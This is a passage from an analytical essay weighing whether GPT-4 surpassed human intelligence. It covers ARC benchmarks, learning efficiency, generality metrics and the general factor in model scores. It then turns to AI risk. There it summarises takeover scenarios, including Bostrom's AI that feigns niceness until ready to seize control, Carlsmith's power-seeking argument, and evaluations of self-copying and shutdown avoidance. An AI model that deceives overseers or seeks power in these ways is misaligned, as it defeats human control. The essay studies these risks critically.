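Some of that rise came from correcting the test conditions. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 38.3% in a rerun that let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material when it ran out of room. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet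 accepted such settings as fair, provided that they are available to every customer and were not designed for the test. That seems reasonable, since human players also remember the game between moves.

### Has anyone bought these scores too?

Developers can train a model on thousands of ARC-style puzzles without showing it the real ones. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder compares this with Opus 5's much smaller improvement over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic did.

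Cognizant's small model is a clearer case. It has only 75 million parameters and was not trained on web text. Researchers designed it around the layout of the grids and trained it on varied copies of ARC puzzles. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single chip. The model solved about 76% of the original public evaluation puzzles, compared with an average of 64% for online workers on a public set. It can do only this kind of puzzle, and its score fell to about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In Chollet's terms, much of its skill came from prior knowledge its designers built in about how the puzzles work.

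*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't refute Chollet's definition, since his formula would give little credit for skill obtained in this way. The objection also can't fully explain the results of late 2026, because the models that win at ARC-AGI-3 also write software and prove theorems, which the Cognizant model cannot do.

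Efficiency is now measured in several ways. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost of each task, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting moves, while Chollet's formula accounts for information, including all the relevant knowledge the system had before it started. A model could therefore learn a game at low cost and in fewer moves than a person, yet be a far less efficient learner by Chollet's definition because of the amount of text used to train it.

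### How much text GPT-4 needed

Both sides of this comparison are estimates. Oh and Linzen's upper figure of 100 million words by age 12 is a little over 8 million a year, which would come to 150 million by 18. A keen reader might encounter considerably more, and many people would encounter fewer.

OpenAI has never said how much text it used for GPT-4. Outsiders usually quote 13 trillion tokens, a figure from an unconfirmed report in 2023 that counts repeated passages each time the model trained on them. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 9.75 trillion words:

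9.75 trillion / 150 million = 65,000

GPT-4 would then have needed about 65,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. Even if the real training set were ten times smaller and the person had encountered twice as many words, the ratio would still be more than 3,000. Chollet gave a similar figure for learning in general, telling Communications of the ACM that machines were about 10,000 times less efficient than human brains. For example, he said computers needed millions of pictures to recognise cats, while people needed one or two. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a child who sees a cat for the first time has already spent months looking at other things.

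People also learn from what they see and touch, which a count of words leaves out. This matters, but probably not enough to close the gap, since people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any visual data. A stronger argument for GPT-4 is that it learned more from its text than any person does, including dozens of languages and the basics of most professions. This raises its efficiency, which is the amount learned divided by the amount of experience. But even if we generously assume that it learned 100 times as much as an adult knows, it still used 650 times as many words as a person for each unit of learning.

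### The head start from evolution

One reply is that evolution gives people a head start. Over hundreds of millions of years, it shaped brains that expect solid objects, other minds and language, while GPT-4 began pretraining with random numbers. On this view, the 65,000 figure compares all of GPT-4's training with only the last few years of human learning, leaving out evolution.

This is a good objection to counting words, but Chollet's formula already allows for it by adding built-in knowledge to experience. In a footnote, he describes evolution as a low-bandwidth source of this knowledge. Natural selection can pass it on only through genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, come to 26 terabytes,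 almost 35,000 times the genome's maximum.

A defender could point out that the size of the genome doesn't measure how much searching evolution did to produce it. Evolution tried out an enormous number of animals to arrive at humans, and if we counted that whole search as part of human learning, people might look no more efficient than GPT-4. But GPT-4 benefited from the same search, because evolved brains wrote its training text and designed its training program, so we would have to count evolution on both sides. The head start from evolution makes the human lead smaller and its size much less certain, but it doesn't give a reason to think that GPT-4 was the more efficient learner.

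### Learning from a prompt

A different reply is that the figure of 65,000 measures the process that produced GPT-4, when the learner that should be measured is the finished model. That model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Suppose a shop wants to sort complaints into two piles with arbitrary names. In the prompt, it labels "my parcel came a week late" *blue* and "this costs too much" *green*, then adds "still waiting for my order". GPT-4 would answer *blue*, without any change to its parameters. The examples are part of the text it is continuing, and the most likely continuation follows the same pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning.

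A person would also need at least two examples. When we compare an adult with a finished model, it is reasonable to let both use what they have already learned. Pretraining had taught GPT-4 about parcels and prices, so it only had to learn which name went with which pile. An adult in the same shop would also know about parcels and prices, and we wouldn't count their first twenty years of life as time spent learning the job.

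The reply is therefore right in principle, but it doesn't help GPT-4's case, because ARC tests exactly this ability. Each puzzle is a prompt with a few examples. GPT-4 learned well from a prompt when the pattern was close to something familiar, but it solved only about a third of even the simple ConceptARC puzzles, whose rules it had to work out from scratch. Models had the same trouble with letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet.

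The case that AI exceeds human intelligence on this measure is much stronger for the models of late 2026 than for GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra played games without instructions and needed fewer moves than the median person on almost every level. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. On short tasks of this kind, the best models now learn at least as efficiently as ordinary people, if we treat pretraining as background knowledge, like what people learn growing up.

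A model also loses what it learns from a prompt unless somebody saves it. The standard version of GPT-4 could hold about 8,000 tokens (some 6,000 words) at a time and carried nothing it had learned into the next conversation. An apprentice in the third year of a trade, by contrast, still builds on the first year's lessons. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores with and without its earlier reasoning shows how much such memory can matter, even within a single game.

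### Slow learners who end up ahead

Perhaps efficiency is only one virtue among several. A chess player who reaches club level after 100 games and never improves is a more efficient learner than one who needs 100,000 games to start beating grandmasters. But most people would choose the second as an adviser for a difficult position, and many would call that player more intelligent, at least about chess.

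*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a conversation, favors Chollet's definition and accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to it. That seems right, since we use "intelligent" both for people who learn quickly and for people who can work out difficult things. The two usually go together in people because nobody lives long enough to read 10 trillion words, but a language model can have one without the other.

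Whether efficiency of learning or the resulting capability matters more depends on the problem. Efficiency is essential when there is little to learn from, as when doctors face a new disease with a dozen recorded cases. Where data is plentiful, or a model can generate its own practice, an inefficient learner may still become very capable. OpenAI's mathematical models, for example, have trained on far more text than any mathematician could read, but it would be odd to deny for that reason that disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture took intelligence.

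This defence works only if the slow learner ends up ahead, so it is weaker for GPT-4 than for its successors. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but it failed at long tasks that competent professionals complete and at small puzzles that most people find easy.

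## Generality and how to count it

A chess program beats every human at chess, but nobody thinks it is more intelligent than people, because it can do nothing else. GPT-4 could do many things, and Ward A thought it exceeded human intelligence "perhaps even after taking generality into account". But "generality" can mean several different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The most obvious measure of generality is breadth, the number of fields in which a system is competent. Another is evenness, whether the system can do nearly everything up to some level of difficulty or instead solves some hard problems while failing some easy ones. Some researchers care more about adaptability, the ability to handle kinds of tasks that are new to the system, which ARC tests.

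In a hypothetical example, two systems take a test in ten fields. Each field has one easy, one medium, one hard and one very hard question, and a system passes the field if it gets two right. Each system then has an hour to learn each of ten unfamiliar games.

| | Scholar | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions solved | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Medium questions solved | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Hard questions solved | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
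| Very hard questions solved | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fields passed | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| New games learned | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The scholar has more breadth because it passes in every field. The apprentice is more even and more adaptable. GPT-4 was more like the scholar and most people are more like the apprentice, so Ward A's claim looks much stronger if generality means breadth.

### A formula for generality

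Ward A asked readers for a good definition of generality. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues had published one over a year earlier, in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They argue that the term "general intelligence" mixes up capability, which is how difficult a task a system can do, with generality, which is how consistently it succeeds at easier tasks. An assistant that can do every simple task and nothing else would be very general but not very capable.

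To measure both, one plots the share of tasks a system solves against their difficulty:

- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve.
- M is the same area with each part multiplied by its difficulty, so successes on hard tasks add more to it.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is 1/S.

If a system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, M is exactly Ψ²/2, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Any other pattern with the same capability has a larger spread.

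In the invented test, each level of difficulty is one unit wide, with midpoints at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The scholar solves half of the questions at every level, so its capability is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Its M is 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5) = 4, and its spread is √(8 − 4) = 2. The apprentice has a capability of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Its M is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4, and its spread is √(2.8 − 2.56), or about 0.49. The scholar is therefore more capable, but the apprentice is about four times as general.

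The formula also gives Ward A's phrase a clear meaning when both systems are perfectly general. The more capable system can then solve everything the other can, so it would be fair to call it "past" the other with generality taken into account. This no longer follows when either system is uneven. For example, the scholar has the higher capability but fails five easy questions that the apprentice gets right.

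### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors applied the formula to a wide range of existing results. In one set, 48 people and 12 simple programs had tried to continue letter series like those in the C-test. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved hard series that fit their method and missed easy ones that didn't.

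In an object recognition test, people, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. People were the most capable and the most general. People and macaques did consistently well on the least distorted pictures, but none of the networks did.

Rats in a memory experiment had to tell a new smell from up to 71 earlier ones. Their chance of success depended only weakly on how many smells they had to remember, so their generality was low. Researchers often score this kind of test as if a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails, which doesn't fit these results.

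Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. An exception was the 2011 game with coloured squares, where Q-learning was more general than university staff and students, although their scores were similar. This is not good evidence that Q-learning had broad intelligence, because the formula measures generality only over the tasks in the test, and that test had one kind of task.

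The results also depend on how one measures difficulty. The researchers compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, using two measures of how hard each flower was to classify. The more capable programs tended to be less general under one measure and slightly more general under the other, and the most general program also differed between the two.

Within programming, GPT-4 solved most of the "easy" LeetCode problems and very few of the "hard" ones, as a fairly general system would. Its results were much less even across different kinds of work. It outscored physicians on difficult cases but failed most of the simple research questions in GAIA. But those questions are "simple" because people find them simple. If difficulty is defined by what people get wrong, people will look general almost automatically. If it were defined by what a small language model gets wrong, people would fail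 many "easy" questions about chemical formulas and minor treaties. The formula is a good answer to Ward A's request for a definition, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and the scale of difficulty, much as universal intelligence requires a choice of reference machine.

### One factor behind the scores

Psychologists usually study general intelligence by comparing many people. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to account for this. Researchers measure its strength by how much of the variation between people's scores a single number per person can explain. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, that share is

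(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With four unrelated tests, the general factor explains 25% of the variation between people, no more than a single test score would. It explains 70% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, and 100% if the tests all agree perfectly. With real tests, it usually explains 40% to 50%.

Language models seem to have an even stronger general factor than people do. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models, the number left after near-copies were removed from 3,862 on a public website. The models' scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and one factor explained 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on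 ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, reports a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories.

Higher correlations between models' test scores don't show that models have more general intelligence than people. The 12 tests in the study of 591 models included none of spatial ability, memory span or speed, and similar tests correlate more. Many of the tests also had hundreds of questions, which reduces the noise that weakens correlations between human tests. Ilić and Gignac checked the effect of length by looking only at their six shortest tests, and the average correlation was still 0.63. They call what they found a general *ability*, and leave open whether it is intelligence or just achievement from thorough training.

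Test scores also correlate because models improve over time, so a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. After he removed the effect of release date, it still explained 77%, so progress over time accounts for only part of the factor. Shared training data could explain some of the rest, since most of these models learned from much the same web pages.

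In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors where other studies have found one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting text. The correlation between predicting text and reasoning was only 0.22, and with so few models the true correlation could easily be zero. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse. This is another reason not to infer much about a finished model's reasoning from how well it predicts text, though Burnell and colleagues admit that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly.

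The general factor may also have weakened since GPT-4's release. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among models released in the year after March 2023, when companies were mostly making similar models bigger. It explained 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure is only a hint because it comes from four models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports one large component and a second, borderline one. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics, a pattern the author associates with Anthropic's Claude.

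None of these percentages measures how general GPT-4 itself was. A factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another, and a group with a very strong factor can still include a few narrow specialists. A factor also doesn't measure how capable the group is. Spearman's factor appears among people of both low and high ability, and researchers have found something like it in dogs and orangutans.

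### Why an IQ score means less for a model

Even if models and people both have a general factor, an IQ test may not measure it equally well in both. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 by testing a large sample of people, and they chose questions that predict other abilities *in people*. For example, people who quickly work out what a new word means from its context tend to learn more words, so a large vocabulary is a sign of good reasoning. A language model's large vocabulary is weaker evidence of reasoning because it comes from reading most of the web.

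In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that could continue number series and complete words with the help of a word list. It scored above the human average on some IQ tests but could do nothing else. We could safely guess that a person with the same score can follow a recipe or plan a holiday, but not that the program can.

When the researchers who studied 156 models gave people and newer models the same tests, the two groups failed at different things. In one test, the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that cannot contain one. People made more mistakes when they had to remember their earlier moves, and almost none once they had a record of them. The models always had the record but had trouble using what they were shown. Several scored near zero on the harder picture version, and GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when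 the researchers added a text description to the picture, even though the text contained no new information.

Only 11 people took that test, so the exact human scores are uncertain. But the same reversal appeared in Raven's matrices, a classic IQ test in which people complete three-by-three grids. People got about 81% right with pictures and about 44% with a text version, while models generally did better with text. Describing performance on both versions as "reasoning ability" hides the fact that different things make the puzzles hard.

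*ADELE technical blog* says that psychologists took decades to collect tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set, just as children need different tests from adults. This supports Ward A's complaint about human benchmarks, but it also means that a high score on a human IQ test would not have supported the claim that GPT-4 exceeded human intelligence.

### A profile in ten parts

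Another approach is to list the main human abilities and check them one at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities based on a century of test results, and made each worth ten points.

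| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 got no points for four of the ten abilities. Two of the four are vision and hearing, which the text-only model didn't have. Its score rises only to 27 points out of 80, or 34%, if these two are left out on the reasonable grounds that a deaf or blind person is no less intelligent.

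The other two zeros are more damaging. On-the-spot reasoning includes making deductions, finding hidden rules, planning, and working out what another person knows. In a typical question, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and the model must say whether a shopper who picks it up will know. Long-term memory includes recalling the ending of a story the user shared yesterday, which GPT-4 could not do in a new conversation. The zero for reasoning seems harsh for a model that solved a third of the ConceptARC puzzles, and such coarse scoring can hide a partial ability. Still, the profile fits GPT-4's other results, which were good where it could rely on knowledge and poor where it had to work out something new.

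*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets an excellent score in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because neither could store long-term memories. That seems too severe, since some people with profound amnesia can still hold an intelligent conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

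Ward A could also object that the scale stops at human level. A model can't get more than ten points for knowledge, however many professions it has studied, or for speed, however fast it writes. The scale can therefore show that GPT-4 fell short of a well-educated adult in some ways, but not that it was ahead overall. Many well-educated adults would also miss the full 100%, because it requires mastery of everything on the list. Removing the limits would allow extra points for GPT-4's enormous knowledge, but somebody would then have to decide how much knowledge makes up for having no long-term memory, and whether Ward A's claim is true would depend on that decision.

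### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Some respected researchers think models became generally intelligent some time ago. "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", an October 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in the magazine Noema, argued that the leading models of the day, despite many flaws, already had the most important parts of general intelligence, because they could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages and follow new instructions. The essay compared these models with ENIAC, the slow and awkward machine of 1945 now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

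Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, reached a similar conclusion about newer models in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. In an article for the university, Erika Johnson explains that they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They argue that it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike mind, because we don't demand these of one another. They also argue that a model can have general intelligence even if it invents facts, since people have false memories, and even if it lacks a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

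Chen and his co-authors sort their evidence into three tiers. The first is roughly the ability to pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with both a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier requires expert performance, such as an Olympiad gold medal and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is superhuman and requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third because hardly any humans reach it.

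GPT-4 would probably not have reached the second tier, given how badly it did in school mathematics contests. It might still count as general in the looser sense that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use, which depends mostly on breadth, GPT-4's greatest strength.

Critics reply that something important is missing, but struggle to say what. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, says that current AIs aren't AGI and that the author doesn't know why. It suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as possible gaps, and points out that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have needed millions. GPT-5 could solve PhD-level problems but often misjudged which questions needed careful thought.

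The post argued that if models could really learn a new idea from a few examples in a prompt, we would expect them to solve ARC puzzles. Models did solve them a year later, which weakened that argument. The point about memory holds up better, since even the newest models forget a conversation unless somebody saves it.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* considers the opposite worry, that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people protect their special status by deciding afterwards that whatever a machine has learned to do was mechanical all along. This surely happens, but sometimes there is a better reason for changing a test. People thought that playing chess well required broad intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't when it beat the world champion.

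The article also notes that human abilities look balanced only because we use ourselves as the standard. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and argues that human intelligence is highly specialised rather than general. He thinks it seems general to us because we can hardly imagine the problems we cannot solve.

A three-by-three grid of black and white squares can form 2⁹ = 512 different pictures. There are 2⁵¹² ways to sort those pictures into two piles, a number with 155 digits. People would quickly learn to sort them by a rule like "more black than white" or "has a complete row". Nearly all the other ways have no pattern, so a person could follow them only by memorising which pile each picture belongs in.

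LeCun's view gives some support to Ward A, because it means there is no special reason to call the human range of tasks general. But GPT-4 could not have learned most of those rules either. Both it and people cover a tiny part of what is possible, and since no system outperforms the others when every problem counts equally, we can't rank them by how much of the whole they cover. People are general in a more useful sense, since with enough time, paper and patience a person can follow any procedure that a computer can, but the same would be true of a language model that had a notepad and could follow simple instructions reliably.

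### General does not mean superhuman

Even if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, Ward A's claim does not follow. A ten-year-old has general intelligence but is worse than most adults at nearly everything adults do. "Human-level" is a stronger description, but it still means matching people, not surpassing them. Chen and his co-authors put superhuman ability in a separate tier for this reason. Johnson quotes Chen's complaint that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

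Some definitions of AGI require a machine to do better than people. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 fell far short of this. Although AI can now settle mathematical problems that no one had managed to solve, the best model of November 2026 hasn't clearly met the definition either, because it still did worse than the professional on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

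## What would follow for forecasts and for AI risk

People argue about definitions of AGI partly because they expect something to happen when it arrives. The worst of these expectations is that AGI would wipe out humanity. Ward A thinks our survival since GPT-4's release is evidence against one version of that expectation.

### The survival argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Once a system's cognitive power passes roughly the human level on an objective scale, it starts to plan or to reflect on its own values, and this makes it deadly.
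2. GPT-4 has passed that level.
3. If a deadly system existed, it would probably have killed us by now.
4. We are still alive.

Ward A concludes that we should "update" on our survival and be less confident of the first premise, which we can call the threshold view. This is a more modest claim than saying that survival refutes the view. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the size of the update.

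Suppose that in March 2023 someone gave the threshold view a 50% probability. This person was certain that GPT-4 had passed the human level, and thought that if the view was true, a system past that level would have a 90% chance of killing everyone within a month. Out of 1,000 worlds that match these beliefs, the view is true in 500, and people survive in 50 of those. It is false in the other 500, where everyone survives (ignoring other dangers). The view is true in 50 of the 550 worlds with survivors, so a survivor should now give it a probability of about 9%.

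The general formula is

new probability = (t × s) / (t × s + 1 − t), where s = 1 − g × d

Here t is the prior probability of the threshold view, g is the probability that GPT-4 has passed the human level, and d is the probability that a system past that level would have killed everyone by now. The probability of surviving if the threshold view is true is s. The table uses t = 50% throughout.

| Assumptions | g | d | s | Threshold view after survival |
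|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 has certainly passed, and disaster is fast | 100% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4 may or may not have passed | 50% | 90% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4 has probably not passed | 10% | 90% | 91% | 48% |
| GPT-4 has certainly passed, but disaster is slow | 100% | 10% | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-4 has probably not passed, and disaster is slow | 10% | 10% | 99% | 49.7% |

The argument is strong in the first row and almost worthless in the last three. A high value of g is hard to justify because nobody has measured GPT-4 and people on the same objective scale.

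Survival is also evidence against premise 2, which Ward A doesn't mention. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the threshold view and 10% sure that GPT-4 has passed the human level, with d still at 90%. After a month of survival, they should be 89% sure of the threshold view and only 2% sure that GPT-4 has passed the human level. The people Ward A most wanted to persuade would therefore be right to conclude that GPT-4 was less intelligent than Ward A thought, and to stay about as worried as before.

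The value of d depends on how long a disaster would take. Ward A wrote four weeks after GPT-4's release. If a system past the threshold had a 10% chance of killing everyone each year, four weeks of survival would lower the probability of the threshold view from 50% to about 49.8%. GPT-4 has now been out for nearly four years, and the same calculation gives about 40%, which is a real update but a small one for that much time.

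Some AI takeover scenarios even include a quiet period. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises one in which an AI first improves itself, then makes a long-term plan and pretends to be nice, and acts openly only when it is ready. Anyone who expects this should find little reassurance in a few peaceful months. But this view is hard to test by waiting, so its supporters need another way to tell whether a system can make and hide such plans.

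### Who held the threshold view?

It is hard to find a prominent writer who held the threshold view in the form the argument needs. Bostrom comes fairly close in his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* One of his examples is an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it does amusing things, but once it is superintelligent, it realises that it could take control of the world and fix electrodes to people's faces. So a system can be harmless for a long time and then become deadly as its intelligence grows.

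However, Bostrom places the change at superintelligence, well past the human level. In the same talk, he said that the AI of the day was nowhere near people's ability to learn and plan across many domains. He treats intelligence as the power to steer the future towards a goal, so a system that predicts web text better than people but can't carry out a plan would not be past the human level in his sense.

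Yudkowsky also defines intelligence by what a mind can achieve across domains, but he would have rejected premise 2. In the same month as Ward A's post, he wrote that GPT-4 fell short of people in many ways. Other AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", when systems suddenly start to work well far outside the situations they trained in. This is a kind of threshold, but they have in mind the sort of ability that lets humans, unlike chimpanzees, reshape the world. GPT-4 did not reshape the world, so they could reasonably say that it hadn't reached that point.

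Joseph Carlsmith's version of the worry hardly needs a general scale at all. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists three properties that would make a system dangerous:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, based on a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives.
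- Strategic awareness: its model of the world represents fairly accurately what it would gain by having power over people.

Carlsmith argues that such systems would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. His argument also depends on people having strong reasons to build them, on safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and on the resulting grabs for power together permanently defeating humanity. He put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

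GPT-4's first month could hardly affect Carlsmith's estimate. Even if a 10% risk were spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, surviving the first two years would lower it only to about 9.6%. And the risk Carlsmith estimated isn't spread evenly, because it depends on systems that people had not yet built.

Carlsmith is also wary of the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings control. People often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter. He replies that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, similarly objects to Bostrom that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable power. If this is right, we should not expect danger to begin at any particular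 point on a general scale, and the first premise was already doubtful before GPT-4.

### Tests of planning are better evidence than survival

Much like Carlsmith, Bostrom ties danger to particular abilities. His book lists six that would matter most to an AI trying to take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI might be excellent at some and poor at others, but strength in one could help it acquire the rest.

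The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It combined early versions of the model with a simple program that let them run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of themselves. OpenAI reported that these versions were ineffective at the tasks. The result was preliminary because the testers did not have the final version and could not train the model further for these tasks.

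GPT-4o, released a year later, did no better. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI gave it tasks such as setting up an open-source language model on a rented server so that other programs could use it. In 100 trials, it completed some of the steps but none of the full tasks. It had much of the knowledge the tasks required, since it could solve 95% of the problems from OpenAI's coding interview for researchers when it had 100 attempts at each.

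These tests make a better argument against the threshold view than survival does. The view predicts that a system past the human level can plan. If GPT-4 had passed that level and still planned badly, the prediction failed, however long a disaster would have taken. Researchers can also repeat the tests on each new model without risking anyone's life. The argument still needs premise 2, though, and a defender of the threshold view could say that GPT-4 planned badly because it was below the human level.

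Neither argument has much force against the view that danger comes from particular abilities. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a system able to plan over months and to understand how to gain power would quickly end in disaster. If there was a 1% chance that GPT-4 had those abilities in April 2023, and d is 90%, surviving the month lowers the 50% to 49.8%. We survived GPT-4 because it lacked the dangerous abilities, so our survival is almost no evidence about what would happen if a model had them.

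### Can survivors learn anything from surviving?

Someone might object that this argument is invalid because nobody could observe the opposite result. If GPT-4 had killed everyone, no one would be left to revise their beliefs. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raised this problem for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. We estimate how often these occur from the historical record, but a record can only exist on a planet where observers survived. The paper concluded that we systematically underestimate their frequency.

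The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives the fullest reply. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a woman who fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, and learns almost nothing about how many small fish there are, because they would have slipped through. Survival seems to be the same sort of evidence.

But suppose she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. Then the big holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone can't settle what she should believe. Her belief should depend on how likely her evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, and a person is much less likely to be alive in April 2023 if GPT-4 was deadly.

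Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would have survived any disaster here. If the Martian knew about GPT-4 and the threshold view, it could see through a telescope in April 2023 that people were still going to work, and legitimately lower its confidence in that view by the amounts in the table. A person on Earth can do the same, because they know the same facts, and being the human rather than the Martian has no bearing on whether the threshold view is true.

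The original worry is partly right for natural disasters, because survivors' records can understate how often disasters happen. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting before each generation, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. Each generation then has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives. Survivors would find an eruption in their records about once in 11 generations (5/55), while the true rate is once in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

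At that rate, however, life would have only about a 0.25% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with 43% if the true rate were one eruption in 11 generations. Long survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is still a good guide.

Some of this remains controversial, as Thomas expects, particularly the step about how to reason before you know which observer you are. But GPT-4 is an easier case than the history of life. Thomas compares a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians, and so learns nothing about their diet from their long lives, with one who picks ten young people at random and finds that they all reach 100. People who held the threshold view in March 2023 were more like the young people, because they were already alive and their view predicted that they would soon die. Ward A was entitled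 to count survival as weak evidence.

### What changed after GPT-4

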